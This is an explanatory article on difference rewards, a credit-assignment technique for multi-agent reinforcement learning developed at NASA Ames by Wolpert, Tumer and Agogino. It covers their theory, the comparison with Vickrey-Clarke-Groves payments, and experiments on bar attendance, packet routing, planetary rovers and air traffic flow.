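# Difference rewards and NASA Ames's research on collective intelligence

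## The Ames programme and the reward it proposed

A difference reward gives a learning agent in a group the whole group's score minus the score the group would have had if that agent were absent or fixed to some default behaviour. It is one answer to the credit assignment problem. When a hundred programs produce a single result, each can improve only if its reward reflects its own contribution. David Wolpert and Kagan Tumer proposed the rule in the late 1990s at NASA's Ames Research Center in California, under the name "wonderful life utility", as part of a programme on what they called COllective INtelligences, or COINs.

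Wolpert and Tumer both arrived at Ames in 1997. Wolpert's CV from that period appears to give May as the start date. Wolpert, a physicist by training, spent 14 years at Ames, according to the Santa Fe Institute, then moved to the Center for Nonlinear Studies in Los Alamos and later became a professor at Santa Fe, according to the Complexity Science Hub's profile, *David H. Wolpert*. According to *Kagan's Brief Bio*, Tumer was at Ames from July 1997 to September 2006, as a senior research scientist who led a group on learning and control in complex systems. Tumer then left for Oregon State University and now directs its robotics institute, according to the university's staff page, *Kagan Tumer*. Adrian Agogino joined the work later and co-wrote the rover and air-traffic studies with Tumer.

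### The design problem

Wolpert and Tumer (1999), in *An Introduction to Collective Intelligence*, set out the problem behind the programme. A system consists of many computing agents, such as network routers or planetary rovers, with little or no central communication or control. A designer supplies a function G, the world utility, that scores the behaviour of the entire system. G might measure total throughput for the network or the quality of the scientific data for the rovers. Each agent uses reinforcement learning, learning by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. Each agent's reward comes from its own function, called its private utility. The designer's problem is to choose private utilities so that agents that succeed in raising them also raise G.

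Game theorists mostly take the players' goals as given and work out what the players will do. Wolpert and Tumer worked in the other direction, so they called theirs an inverse approach in *Reinforcement Learning in Distributed Domains*.

A single learner controlling the whole system would avoid the question, but a hundred agents with seven options each have 7^100 joint actions, far too many to search. The other standard approach is to build a detailed model of the system and solve for the settings that give a high G. Wolpert and Tumer thought this was nearly hopeless for the systems they had in mind, which are noisy, break down, keep changing, and contain many learning algorithms adjusting to one another. They looked instead for general properties of private utilities that they expected to accompany a high G whatever learning algorithm the agents run. Their theorems relate these properties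 to one another, but they acknowledge that such theorems will not usually show that a particular change to the system raises G. The link between the properties and a high G is an assumption that experiments have to support.

### Two obvious answers

Choosing private utilities that add up to G does not ensure that agents pursuing them will raise G. Wolpert and Tumer illustrate this with rush-hour traffic, where each driver wants a short journey and G is the sum of the drivers' utilities. Suppose one driver can save ten minutes by squeezing onto a busy road, and that this delays two hundred others by ten seconds each. The driver gains ten minutes, the others lose about thirty-three between them, and G falls. Every driver has the same incentive, and if all of them act on it, all of them can end up worse off than when they started. Economists call this a tragedy of the commons. G is guaranteed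 to rise when a change helps every agent, but reinforcement learning steers each agent towards changes that raise its own reward, whether or not they help the others.

In some settings, it is enough for the agents' rewards to add up to G. In a market where each agent refuses any trade that would leave it worse off, no trade can lower the total. Drivers and routers cannot veto other agents' choices in this way. When Wolpert, Wheeler and Tumer (1999), in *Collective Intelligence for Control of Distributed Dynamical Systems*, tried rewards that sum to G in a simulated bar with limited room, G started low and got worse.

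The other obvious answer is the team reward, under which every agent receives G. No agent can then gain at the group's expense, but noise from the other agents' choices makes it hard for an agent to detect the effect of its own. Suppose a hundred agents each add between 0 and 10 to a common total, more or less at random while they are still learning. If one of them switches from an action worth 3 to an action worth 7, the total goes up by 4, but the choices of the other ninety-nine make it vary from round to round with a standard deviation of about 29. The agent would need about four hundred tries of each action before the expected gap between the averages reached two standard errors, and with a thousand agents it would need ten times as many. A team reward is also harder to provide in a large network because, as *Collective Intelligence, Data Routing and Braess' Paradox*, posted online in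 2011, points out, every router must be sent the throughput of the entire network at every step.

### Factored and learnable

Two definitions make these complaints precise. Fix one agent, write *a* for its action and *r* for what all the rest do, so that the world utility is G(a, r) and the agent's private utility is g(a, r). Private utilities are *factored* if, for every agent and any two of its actions a and a′, with r unchanged,

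g(a, r) > g(a′, r) exactly when G(a, r) > G(a′, r).

The drivers' utilities fail this test because squeezing onto the road raises g and lowers G. The team reward passes trivially. The definition covers only a change by one agent, and that agent's gain may still lower other agents' private utilities by any amount, as long as G rises. Wolpert and Tumer also proved that a utility qualifies exactly when g is an increasing function of G, where the function may depend on r but not on a.

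At a Nash equilibrium, no agent can gain by changing its own behaviour alone. If the agents' utilities are factored, no single agent's change can raise G either, though a joint change by several agents still might.

*Learnability* measures how strongly a private utility responds to the agent's own action compared with everyone else's. In its simplest form it is a ratio of two gradients,

learnability of g = ‖∂g/∂a‖ ÷ ‖∂g/∂r‖,

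with the signal on top and the noise underneath. The number means nothing by itself, because a change of units alters it, but it can rank two candidate utilities for the same agent. Tumer and Wolpert, in *A Survey of Collectives*, compare it to pay in stock options. Options tie the employee's gain to the company's, so they are factored, and yet they tend to work better in small firms. In a very large firm hardly anyone can see their own work in the share price.

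In general, g cannot be both perfectly factored and perfectly learnable. Perfect learnability requires that g depend only on a. Suppose G = a × r, where a and r are numbers that may be negative. The agent should raise a when r is positive and lower it when r is negative, but no function of a alone gives the right signal in both cases. Wolpert and Tumer therefore settle for a high degree of each property, and give more weight to factoredness as the system nears an equilibrium so that it does not come to rest in the wrong place.

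### The difference reward

The team reward is already factored, so the room for improvement lies in learnability. The difference reward for agent i is

D_i = G(z) − G(z without i),

where z is the behaviour of the whole system. In the notation above, with c for a fixed default action,

D(a, r) = G(a, r) − G(c, r).

Putting c in place of a is called clamping. Often c is a null action, which amounts to removing the agent. The proof that D is factored takes two lines:

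D(a, r) − D(a′, r) = [G(a, r) − G(c, r)] − [G(a′, r) − G(c, r)]
= G(a, r) − G(a′, r).

The subtracted term does not depend on what the agent does, so for any choice of c it cancels when two of the agent's actions are compared. The driver who saves ten minutes by squeezing in, but delays the others by a total of thirty-three, now loses twenty-three minutes' worth of reward.

What the subtraction buys is less noise. In the example of the hundred agents, clamping one agent's contribution to 0 leaves a difference reward of exactly 3 or exactly 7, and one try of each action settles which is better. More generally, the top of the learnability ratio is the same for D as for G, while the bottom changes from ‖∂G(a, r)/∂r‖ to

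‖∂G(a, r)/∂r − ∂G(c, r)/∂r‖.

If the others' effect on G hardly depends on what this agent does, the two gradients nearly cancel and learnability rises sharply. Wolpert and Tumer expect this in most large systems. For example, how American GDP varies with the actions of someone in Los Angeles hardly depends on what someone in Peoria, Illinois does.

Difference rewards usually bring this gain, but not always. In the system where G = a × r, clamping the agent's action to c = 0 makes the subtracted term zero, so the difference reward equals the team reward. With another default, the difference reward is (a − c) × r, and the closer c is to the agent's actual action, the less the others' behaviour affects it. So the choice of default can matter a good deal for learning, even though it doesn't affect factoredness.

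This is the thought behind the aristocrat utility, which drops the single default and subtracts the average of G over all the actions the agent might have taken:

A(a, r) = G(a, r) − average over a* of G(a*, r).

The same cancellation makes it factored, as long as the weights in the average do not depend on the action the agent actually takes. According to *Collectives for the Optimal Combination of Imperfect Objects*, the name loosely reflects the comparison of an agent's actual action with the average one. Wolpert, Tumer and Bandari state in *Improving Search Algorithms by Using Intelligent Coordinates* that, under "usually benign approximations", no other subtraction of this kind gives higher learnability.

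The drawback is computation, because G has to be evaluated for every alternative action. As a shortcut, Tumer and Wolpert suggest clamping the agent to its average action. If an agent has three equally likely options, the second term replaces it with a fictitious agent that takes a third of each. No real agent could do this, but the formula still works, and they report that clamping to the average almost always gives better values of G than removing the agent.

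Wolpert (2003), in *Theory of Collective Intelligence*, later combined these ideas in a "central equation", which splits the probability of reaching a given value of G into three terms: how well the agents do by their private utilities (learnability), how closely success by those utilities matches success by G (factoredness), and how high G is once each agent has done well by G. Private utilities of the kind described here address the first two terms. For the third, Wolpert and colleagues used search techniques such as simulated annealing, which tries random changes and sometimes accepts a worse one.

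### Actions with later consequences

So far we have assumed that each agent acts only once. In most systems, an action also has later effects. For example, a car that blocks a junction at eight o'clock delays other cars at twenty past. If the designer clamps only the car and leaves the record of everybody else unchanged, those later delays appear in both terms of the subtraction and cancel, so the driver is not penalised for them. In the proof, r now depends partly on a, so the subtracted term does depend on what the agent did.

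To fix this, Wolpert and Tumer propose clamping the agent's whole effect set, meaning every part of the system that its action changes, now or later. The agent then cannot influence the second term, so the proof holds again.

The old name of the reward comes from Frank Capra's film *It's a Wonderful Life*, in which a man sees his town as it would have been had he never lived. The comparison is loose, because clamping does not re-run history as the film does. It blanks out the delayed cars along with the car that delayed them, and the resulting record may describe something that could never have occurred. Wolpert and Tumer count the lack of a re-run as a crucial strength, because the designer needs G, a record of what happened and a list of what belongs to the effect set, but no model of how the system would otherwise have developed. Later work mostly uses the plainer name "difference reward",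 which the profile AI-CARING's *Kagan Tumer* explains as isolating an agent's marginal impact.

Drawing up the list of what an agent affects is the hard part. If the list leaves something out, the reward may no longer be factored. If it includes too much, the reward stays factored but loses its advantage. Clamping the entire system, for example, makes the subtracted term a constant, so the reward differs from the team reward only by that constant. In their routing and bar simulations, Wolpert and Tumer guessed at the list, using an agent's own later states to approximate everything it affects. They also suggested watching which parts of a running system vary together and revising the list accordingly.

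### What economists already had

An economist might object at this point that the idea is an old one. Vickrey-Clarke-Groves payments, which date from the 1960s and early 1970s, charge each person for the effect of their presence on others. People report how much they value each possible outcome, an authority picks the outcome with the highest total, and each person pays the difference between the best total the others could have had without them and the total the others get now. Add the person's own value, and the net benefit comes to

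everyone's total now − the others' best total without the person.

That has the same form as a difference reward, and it works for the same reason. The subtracted term does not depend on what the person reports, so the person does best by reporting honestly, which helps the authority find the outcome with the highest true total.

When an agent is removed, the economists' Vickrey-Clarke-Groves mechanism re-optimizes for the people who remain, while the Ames difference reward keeps their behaviour as it was. The difference reward therefore needs only the record of what everyone did and one more evaluation of G. Suppose Ann values a painting at 10 and Ben values it at 7. Under Vickrey-Clarke-Groves, Ann gets the painting, pays 7 and comes out 3 ahead, because Ben would have got it without her. Under the difference reward, Ben still has nothing when Ann is removed, so the total without her is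 0 and her reward is 10.

Tumer and Wolpert write that, with a null default, their reward is closely related to the Groves mechanism. They argue for a separate theory because their agents are artificial. Mechanism design, the branch of economics that studies such payments, takes people's preferences as fixed and private, so it can only add incentives and has to guard against lying. A designer of artificial agents sets their goals directly. As Wolpert and Tumer put it, "the entire 'psychology' of the individual agents is at our disposal", so the designer doesn't need to induce honest reports.

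If that freedom allows any private utility, and equilibrium is all that matters, then the team reward solves the problem, at least on paper. Tumer and Wolpert reply that no real system is at equilibrium, and that in practice the team reward often does badly because agents cannot learn from it. Learnability seems the stronger part of their case, because it has no counterpart in the argument for honest reporting and is the property that gives a reason to prefer one factored reward to another.

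Wolpert and colleagues simulated a hundred people linked in a ring, each choosing three of four music formats. Each person's happiness depended on personal taste, the neighbours' choices and prices that fell as a format became popular. A scheme modelled on the Groves mechanism rewarded each person with the group's score minus the score it would have had if that person had chosen no format. The Ames scheme instead subtracted the score the group would have had if the person had chosen all four, and it did better by more than two orders of magnitude. Both schemes are difference rewards with different defaults, and Groves payments were not designed to speed up a learning algorithm, so the result is better evidence about the choice of default than about economics.

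The reply also applies only to agents that the designer builds. Wolpert and Tumer's applications include air traffic control and toll lanes for cars, where, as they note, the agents are humans with relatively inflexible preferences. A designer there still has to use payments and penalties, and if the scheme relies on what people say they want, the designer again has to ensure that they answer honestly.

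## A crowded bar and a packet network

Wolpert and Tumer used a simulated bar to test whether learning agents with difference rewards reach a high G, and how much sooner they do so than agents with a team reward.

The bar comes from the El Farol problem, which the economist Brian Arthur posed in 1994. Each week, people decide separately whether to go to a bar that is only enjoyable when it isn't too full. If most of them expect it to be quiet, most of them go and it is packed. Researchers still use the problem to study coordination. *Three AI-agents walk into a bar* (2026) describes an experiment by Takata and colleagues with 20 agents run by language models, in which attendance hovered slightly above the bar's capacity. Unlike Takata and colleagues, the Ames group set out to design rewards that would make agents serve a common goal.

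### Seven nights at the bar

In the Ames version, 168 agents each pick one night of the week. A night with x visitors is worth x·exp(−x/6), which peaks at about 2.2 when six people come and falls towards zero as the bar fills up. G for the week is the sum of the seven nights' values.

There are 168 agents, four times as many as it takes to put six on each of the seven nights. If they spread out evenly, each night gets 24 visitors and G is about 3.1. The best arrangement puts six agents on each of six nights and the other 132 on the seventh, which gives a G of about 13.2. Those 132 add almost nothing to G, but crowding them into one night keeps the other six from being overcrowded.

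If each night's value is divided equally among the agents who attend, each agent's share is exp(−x/6), which is larger on emptier nights. On the packed night the share is less than a billionth. An agent that moves to one of the good nights becomes its seventh visitor and gets 0.31, so agents keep moving until the nights are equally full. Each agent then gets 0.018, compared with an average of 0.079 in the best arrangement.

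Now give each agent the difference reward, with staying at home as the default. An agent on the packed night has a reward of almost exactly zero, because the night would be just as worthless without it. If it moved to a good night, it would lower that night's value from 2.207 to 2.180 and receive −0.027. So it has no reason to leave. The agents on the good nights each get 0.034 and have no reason to leave either. (Programs will put up with this arrangement. People assigned to the packed night might not.)

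The difference reward also pulls agents away from the even spread. With 24 visitors on every night, an agent's reward is −0.058, but it would be −0.052 if the agent moved to another night and became its 25th visitor. An extra visitor does less harm on a more crowded night, so agents have a reason to join the larger crowd.

The agents had to learn which nights to prefer, and the learning method was deliberately simple. Each agent kept an estimate of the reward for each night, and after every week it nudged the estimate for the night it had attended towards the reward it had just received. It chose nights at random, favouring those with high estimates, and the choices became less random over time.

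Wolpert and Tumer averaged the results over 50 runs. The difference reward and the team reward both eventually led to the best arrangement, but the team reward took 6,500 weeks, more than 30 times as long as the difference reward. Equal shares made G fall. In a typical run reported by Wolpert and colleagues, G at week 2,000 was 13.05 with the difference reward, 6.01 with the team reward and 3.25 with equal shares.

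In a second version, only one night counted towards G. The team reward took 1,250 weeks, five times as long as the difference reward. The gap was probably smaller than in the first version because the other six nights no longer added noise to G. Equal shares failed in the opposite way from before. Even a small share of the one valuable night was better than a share of nothing, so every agent had reason to go that night, and the crowding made it worthless.

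Wolpert and Tumer also varied the number of agents in the one-night version. By week 2,000, the team reward did well in small groups but worse as the group grew, while the difference reward was hardly affected, as the learnability argument predicts. The difference reward also required less information than the team reward, since an agent needed to know the attendance only for its own night rather than for all seven.

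The choice of learning settings doesn't seem to explain the difference reward's advantage. The comparison used the same settings for all three rewards, and those could have happened to suit the difference reward. In a 2001 follow-up with 60 agents, Wolpert and Tumer varied how randomly the agents chose. Even at its best setting, the team reward did worse than the difference reward, and it was more sensitive to the choice of setting.

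The follow-up also showed that the choice of default can matter a lot. When Wolpert and Tumer replaced "stay at home" with "attend every night", the difference reward did about as badly as the team reward. The subtracted term is then calculated as if the agent had attended all week, so the night it really attended cancels out and the reward depends on attendance on the other six nights. The reward is still factored, but it has most of the team reward's noise. When each agent had to attend three nights a week, the same default did almost as well as staying at home, presumably because attending every night was closer to what agents actually did.

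### When the effect set is wrong

In the bar problem, agents influence one another only slightly, through their rewards, so a rough guess at their effect sets was good enough. The group designed its next test so that such a guess would fail.

In *General Principles of Learning-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, Wolpert, Wheeler and Tumer divided the agents into leaders and followers. Each leader had two followers, who went out on the leader's night regardless of which night they had picked. G was the sum of one value for each trio, looked up in a table according to the nights its three members attended.

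In an example with two nights, 0 and 1, a trio is worth 1 on night 1 and nothing on night 0, so leaders should choose night 1. The table also has an entry for a leader on night 0 with both followers on night 1. This combination can never happen, but the clamping operation may still use its value. Here, that value is 2 and clamping sends an agent to night 0.

| Leader's choice | Value of the trio | Reward if the effect set includes the followers | Reward if it leaves them out |
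|---|---|---|---|
| Night 1 | 1 | 1 − 0 = 1 | 1 − 2 = −1 |
| Night 0 | 0 | 0 − 0 = 0 | 0 − 0 = 0 |

With the right effect set, the subtracted term moves the whole trio to night 0, and the leader learns to prefer night 1. If the guessed effect set leaves out the followers, the subtracted term moves only the leader. This penalizes the leader for losing an arrangement that was never available, so the leader learns to prefer night 0. The same happens for any value above 1 in the impossible entry.

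Wolpert and colleagues used seven nights and chose the table so that leaders who scored well on the wrong reward would drive G to its minimum. When effect sets were guessed at random, G started low and fell, which was nearly as bad as the result with effect sets that contained no followers. At week 500 the program used past attendance to give each agent a new effect set, made up of the agent itself and the two others whose choices had correlated most closely with its own. G jumped to its best possible value. With randomly generated tables, the same change at week 2,000 made G dip briefly and then rise to the optimum, while G stayed level in runs without the change.

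This shows that a system can find its own effect sets, though under nearly ideal conditions. The followers copied their leaders perfectly, and the program was given the correct group size, three. In most systems the links would be weaker and their number unknown. Correlation also can't distinguish one agent influencing another from two agents responding to the same thing.

That last confusion only adds noise, whereas leaving out something the agent affects can reward it for lowering G, as happened with the leaders. Even so, Wolpert and Tumer sometimes leave out parts of a system that they know an agent affects. If the effect is small enough, they expect the noise from including those parts to do more harm than the slight loss of factoredness. The routing experiments involved errors of both kinds.

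### Braess's paradox

The Ames group also studied packet routing, a problem closer to engineering. Data crosses a network in packets, and a program at each router decides where to send them next. Many real networks use some form of shortest-path routing, in which each router sends its traffic along whichever route is currently fastest for that traffic. The choice of route doesn't factor in the delay this traffic causes to packets sent by other routers.

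The results can be perverse. In *Avoiding Braess' Paradox through Collective Intelligence*, Tumer and Wolpert (1999) illustrate this with six travellers going from one town to another by two routes. Each route has one stretch with a cost of 10x when x travellers use it and another with a cost of 50 + x, but the stretches come in opposite orders on the two routes. With three travellers on each route, each traveller's total cost is 30 + 53 = 83.

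Now someone builds a short road, with a travel cost of 10 + x, that links the two routes in the middle. A traveller can use it to take both 10x stretches and avoid the other two. The first to do so has a cost of 30 + 11 + 40 = 81, which is 2 less than before. Others have the same incentive, and the system settles with two travellers on each of the three possible paths. Each 10x stretch now carries four people, and everyone's cost is 92. Nobody can lower their cost by switching alone, but all six would be better off if the road were closed. This is Braess's paradox, named after the mathematician Dietrich Braess, who described it in 1968.

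Under the difference reward, even the first traveller has no incentive to try the new road. Switching lowers that traveller's cost by 2, and it lowers the cost by 1 for each of the two people still on the stretch the traveller left. But three others now share their 10x stretch with one more person, which raises the cost for each of them by 10. The total cost rises by 26, so the traveller's difference reward falls by 26.

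### Routing packets

In *Collective Intelligence, Data Routing and Braess' Paradox*, Wolpert and Tumer simulated four networks of five to eighteen routers, each with and without extra links. They compared an ideal form of shortest-path routing, with access to the current load on every router, with COIN routing, in which learning agents used a form of the difference reward. G was the negative of the total cost to all packets, so a lower cost gave a higher G.

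A COIN agent handled a router's traffic for one destination. To choose a link, it found the most similar situation in its past and predicted the same reward. Its first examples came from a period of shortest-path routing.

The effect sets were a rough estimate, which Wolpert and Tumer themselves call "rather poor". The subtracted term removed all the traffic in the current wave that was bound for the agent's destination, including packets that never came near the agent's router. It also left out later waves, even though one wave's traffic affected the cost of crossing a router in the next, because that cost depended on the router's average load over a period.

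The Hex network has the same layout and costs as the road example. These were the average costs per packet, over 20 runs:

| Load | Shortest path, no link | Shortest path, link added | COIN, no link | COIN, link added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55.5 | 31.0 | 55.6 | 31.0 |
| 2 | 61.0 | 52.0 | 61.1 | 51.7 |
| 3 | 66.5 | 73.0 | 66.7 | 64.5 |
| 4 | 72.0 | 87.4 | 72.3 | 73.4 |

In light traffic, the link helped both methods about equally. At a load of 3, it raised the cost of shortest-path routing and lowered the cost of COIN routing. At a load of 4, it raised the cost of shortest-path routing by 15.4 and that of COIN routing by only 1.1.

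The other networks followed a similar pattern. *Collective Intelligence, Data Routing and Braess' Paradox* gives results for 26 combinations of traffic and cost functions across all four networks. The added links raised the cost of shortest-path routing in 18 of them, by as much as 31%, and the cost of COIN routing in five, by at most 7%. On the Ray network, the largest, COIN routing had a slightly higher cost than shortest-path routing in light traffic, which Wolpert and Tumer attributed to their simple learner.

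Wolpert and Tumer present COIN routing as the method with less information, but in these runs a second version of COIN made some of the decisions in place of the learner. This version knew the loads across the whole network and calculated the reward of each option exactly. A "steering" parameter, set to 0.5, controlled how often it did so. Wolpert and Tumer used steering as a stand-in for a better learning algorithm, and on two of the networks very little of it was enough. Without steering, however, COIN routing only about matched shortest-path routing on the Hex network and did worse on the Ray network. The tables are therefore decent evidence that the reward favours good routes, but much weaker evidence that routers can learn those routes from what they observe locally.

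*Using Collective Intelligence to Route Internet Traffic* (Wolpert, Tumer and Frank, 1999) reports an earlier test, which compared three routing methods on two small networks under light, medium and heavy traffic. COIN routing with full knowledge had the shortest delays in all six cases. In heavy traffic on the first network, its average delay was 1.93, against 2.17 for shortest-path routing with full knowledge and 2.06 for the learning version of COIN. Across the six cases, the learning version closed between a fifth and a little under half of the gap between the other two methods. But its routers chose at random between the path the learner recommended and the path that full-knowledge shortest-path routing would have taken, so here too the learning version used some network-wide information.

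The same test included a way to deliver the reward without a central controller. Each packet carried a running total of the reward terms from the routers it had crossed. Its destination added up the totals from arriving packets and sent the sum back to the routers that had handled them.

Neither routing study included a team reward for comparison, so neither can show whether the subtraction helped. It can't have made any difference on the Hex network, where all the traffic has the same destination. Calculating the subtracted term there means removing all the traffic, so the agents in effect received a team reward.

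Other researchers found that giving every router the same reward is enough on that network. *A Multi-Agent, Policy-Gradient approach to Network Routing* (Tao, Baxter and Weaver, 2025), written around 2001 and posted online much later, uses the six-packet example from Tumer and Wolpert. The shared reward was based on the trip times of all arriving packets, and each router gradually adjusted the probabilities with which it chose each link. The routers learned to split the traffic evenly between the two old routes and ignore the new link, which brought the cost back to 83.

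Tao and colleagues also weaken the practical objection that a team reward requires too much communication. When they modelled broadcasting the rewards through the network itself, including the delays, the results barely changed. On a different six-router network, they also made learning much faster by penalising all the routers whenever a packet returned to a router it had recently visited, although the penalty didn't identify the router at fault.

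These networks were tiny, though. In the Braess example, only two routers have any choice, so each one's effect on the total is fairly easy to work out. The bar results suggest that a team reward works well with so few agents but runs into difficulty as their number grows.

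## Rover teams and air traffic

In the bar and routing tests, each agent chose from a short list of options. Agogino and Tumer later tested difference rewards with simulated planetary rovers, which must steer across open ground using their sensors, and with air traffic, where even calculating the reward is hard.

### Rovers and points of interest

The rovers explore a flat area with points of interest, each with its own value. A rover learns more about a point the closer it gets, but G counts only the closest observation of each point.

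For example, two rovers might observe a point worth 10 from distances 2 and 4, with each observation scored as value divided by distance. Only the nearer rover's observation counts, so G is 10/2 = 5. Without that rover, the farther rover's observation would count and G would be 10/4 = 2.5, so the nearer rover's difference reward is 5 − 2.5 = 2.5. Removing the farther rover doesn't change G, so its difference reward is 0.

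Under the team reward, both rovers get 5, so the farther one gets credit for its teammate's work. A selfish reward, equal to the score of the rover's own observation, would give the farther rover 2.5 and encourage it to move closer to a point that its teammate already covers.

In *Efficient Evaluation Functions for Evolving Coordination*, Agogino and Tumer (2008) compared these three rewards in a team of 30 rovers with 30 points. They divided by the square of the distance and added up the scores over time. A small neural network steered each rover, turning eight sensor readings about nearby points and rovers into a movement. Each rover had a pool of ten networks. It picked one, usually the best, altered it slightly at random, drove with it for 15 steps, scored the result and dropped the worst network from the pool.

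In the main test, points kept appearing and disappearing over 3,000 steps, so the rovers couldn't memorize a route. With the selfish reward, G rose at first and then fell, because the reward wasn't factored. With the team reward, G improved slowly after an early rise. With the difference reward, G ended highest and was still improving well into the run.

Agogino and Tumer also varied the team size from 5 to 70 rovers. With five rovers, the selfish reward did as well as the team reward because the rovers rarely interfered with each other. The difference reward's lead grew with team size, as it had in the bar problem.

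They put the gain over the team reward at up to 400%, measuring each method's gain from the level that randomly moving rovers reached. The figure therefore doesn't mean that G was five times as high. In the 30-rover test, all the values of G lay roughly between 800 and 1,300.

To calculate its difference reward, a rover needs to know only which points it is closest to and how far the next-closest rover is from each point. When rovers could detect each other only within 4 units, in a world 75 units across, the difference reward worked almost as well as before. The team reward did much worse, because each rover had to calculate G from the few teammates it could detect, and the result was no longer factored.

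### When a point needs several rovers

Now suppose that an observation counts only if three rovers are at the point together. A rover that gets there alone has a difference reward of zero, the same as if it had wandered off, because G is zero with or without it. A second rover also gets zero. Each rover gets the full 10 only when the third arrives, because the observation would fail if any one of them were missing.

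The difference reward of zero is accurate, because a lone rover has contributed nothing, but it gives the rover no signal to stay. The team reward is zero then too, so it doesn't help either. If each of three rovers is at the point 5% of the time, independently of the others, all three are there together only once in 8,000 moments.

Rahmattalabi, Chung and colleagues (2016), in *D++*, proposed a repair. Instead of asking what the team would lose without the rover, they ask what it would gain from extra copies of it. With n copies, the reward is

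[G(z with n copies of the rover added) − G(z)] ÷ n.

For a rover alone at the point that needs three rovers, two copies would complete the observation, so the reward is (10 − 0)/2 = 5. Once a second rover arrives, one copy is enough and the reward rises to 10. Rovers now have a reason to wait at the point, and a stronger one when another rover is already there.

This fix means the reward is no longer strictly factored. Three rovers waiting alone at different points would each get 5 while G stayed at zero, although any of them could get 10 by joining another. The fix also assumes that a copy of the rover would make a suitable partner, which is false if the task needs different kinds of robot.

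Another approach is to start with an easier task. In *Curriculum Learning for Tightly Coupled Multiagent Systems* (2019), Rockefeller, Mannion and Tumer trained rovers in stages, changing the size of the world and the number of rovers that a point required. On most tasks, the rovers learned only with this staged training. Adding difference rewards improved the results further in most cases, by up to 56%.

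The group's more recent work treats the problem as one of exploration. Aydeniz, Loftin and Tumer (2026), in *Counterfactual Conditional Likelihood Rewards for Multiagent Exploration*, add a bonus to the team reward for each agent's own contribution to what the team explores. The bonus starts from the quantity

log p(what the agent observes now | what the others observe) − log p(what it observed one step ago | what the others observe).

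This has the form of a difference reward, with the agent's previous observation as the default and a likelihood in place of G. The program estimates the likelihoods by counting similar observations from earlier in the same run. Aydeniz and colleagues say the bonus favours observations that fit in with the team's, but their algorithm reverses its sign before awarding it, which would favour less familiar observations.

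In experiments, the bonus sped up learning when most joint actions earned nothing, and it helped most in tasks that required tight coordination. Because the bonus doesn't depend on the team reward G, it can help agents find a successful combination of actions, but they can learn that the combination is valuable only from G.

### Agents that space out aircraft

*Distributed Agent-Based Air Traffic Flow Management* (Tumer and Agogino, 2007) applied difference rewards to congestion in US airspace, which handled more than 40,000 commercial flights a day. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) limits the number of aircraft in each sector, based partly on how many controllers are available.

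Tumer and Agogino put the agents at fixes, the fixed locations that make up a flight plan. Making each aircraft an agent would have created tens of thousands of agents, each with too little experience to learn from. Each agent sets the number of miles that aircraft approaching its fix must keep between them. Wider spacing reduces crowding further along the route but delays the aircraft behind. The agents plan on a scale of twenty minutes to eight hours, while controllers keep aircraft safely apart.

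The world utility combines the two costs:

G = −[(1 − α)B + αC].

The delay penalty, B, counts aircraft still in a sector after a set time and weights them by how late they are. C is the congestion penalty, and α sets the balance between the two. At each moment, every sector that has reached its limit of c aircraft adds 50·exp(0.3(k − c)) to C, where k is the number of aircraft in the sector. A sector one aircraft over its limit adds about 67, while a sector ten over adds about 1,004.

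When Tumer and Agogino set α to 1, so that delay carried no penalty, every method they tried eliminated congestion by setting the spacing so wide that it blocked all the traffic. They used 0.5 in most of their tests.

### Estimating what would have happened

In the rover task, the program can compute the difference reward from a few distances. In air traffic, G comes from FACET, a NASA simulator that projects flights forward from their flight plans. The program must run FACET again to find out what would have happened if one agent had acted differently. With 20 agents, each round of learning takes 21 runs, one for what the agents actually did and one for each agent's counterfactual.

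Tumer and Agogino found a way to avoid the extra runs. FACET takes seconds to work out how many aircraft will be in each sector, but turning those counts into penalties takes microseconds. If each aircraft is affected by only one agent, then each count is a sum of separate contributions from the agents. An agent can keep a table of the average count that followed each of its actions, and use it to estimate the count under a default action:

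estimated count = actual count − average for the action taken + average for the default.

Suppose a sector with a limit of 25 has 30 aircraft in it. The average is 28 when this agent sets no extra spacing, as it did this time, and 24 when it sets the default of 25 miles. The estimated count with the default is therefore 30 − 28 + 24 = 26. With 26 aircraft, the congestion penalty would have been about 67 instead of 224, so the agent's reward includes a penalty of about 157, before weighting by α.

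A second version of the estimate replaced the average count for the default with the average count over all the agent's actions. This is close to the earlier idea of clamping an agent to its average action, and it draws on more data.

Tumer and Agogino tested both versions on 300 simulated aircraft with two points of congestion and 20 agents. These are the average results over 30 trials, where a G closer to zero is better:

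| Method | FACET runs | G |
|---|---|---|
| Difference reward, estimated from the overall average | 2,100 | −232.5 |
| Difference reward, estimated from a default action | 2,100 | −234.4 |
| Difference reward, calculated exactly | 2,100 | −277.0 |
| Difference reward, calculated exactly, with longer training | 44,100 | −219.9 |
| Team reward | 2,100 | −412.6 |
| Best of many random policies | 2,100 | −639.0 |

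For the same number of runs, the estimates beat the exact reward because they allowed 2,100 rounds of learning instead of 100. The exact reward did slightly better when it had 21 times as many runs. Early in training, the averages were poor, and agents using the estimates did no better than agents using the team reward.

The estimates rely on the agents' contributions adding up, which fails when an aircraft passes several agents. Suppose four agents along a route each divert half the aircraft that reach them. The first three divert seven-eighths of the traffic, so the fourth diverts only about 6% of the total, but its estimated contribution will be half if its effect is treated as independent of the others'. Agogino and Tumer (2008) studied such cases in *Regulating Air Traffic Flow with Coupled Agents* and gave agents two other ways of controlling traffic, holding aircraft on the ground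 and rerouting them.

They grouped agents that handle the same aircraft and kept an average for each combination of actions within the group. This improved results by up to 20% over methods that ignored the overlap. But the number of combinations grows quickly with group size. Two agents with three actions each have 9 combinations, and four have 81, so each average is based on fewer observations. In a test where rerouted aircraft could create a new traffic jam, the estimated group reward did no better than methods that ignored the overlap. The group reward helped there only when the program used extra simulator runs to calculate the necessary counts in advance.

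### How strong was the baseline?

The 2007 abstract reports up to 45% less congestion than with the team reward, and up to 67% less than with "a current industry approach (Monte Carlo estimation)". These figures are close to the differences in G in the table, so they seem to be reductions in the combined penalty for delay and congestion. *A Multiagent Approach to Managing Air Traffic Flow* (Agogino and Tumer, 2012) reports reductions of up to 80% and 90% in tests that included historical data from the Chicago and New York airspaces.

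The Monte Carlo baseline generates random policies and keeps the best one. It is a weak baseline because the 2008 tests ran for only 500 steps, while 40 agents choosing among three spacings each gives about 12 billion billion combinations. Beating it shows that learning works better than guessing. The comparison with the team reward is more informative, because those agents used the same learning method and differed only in their reward. Neither comparison shows how the agents would do against an experienced traffic manager or a good optimization program.

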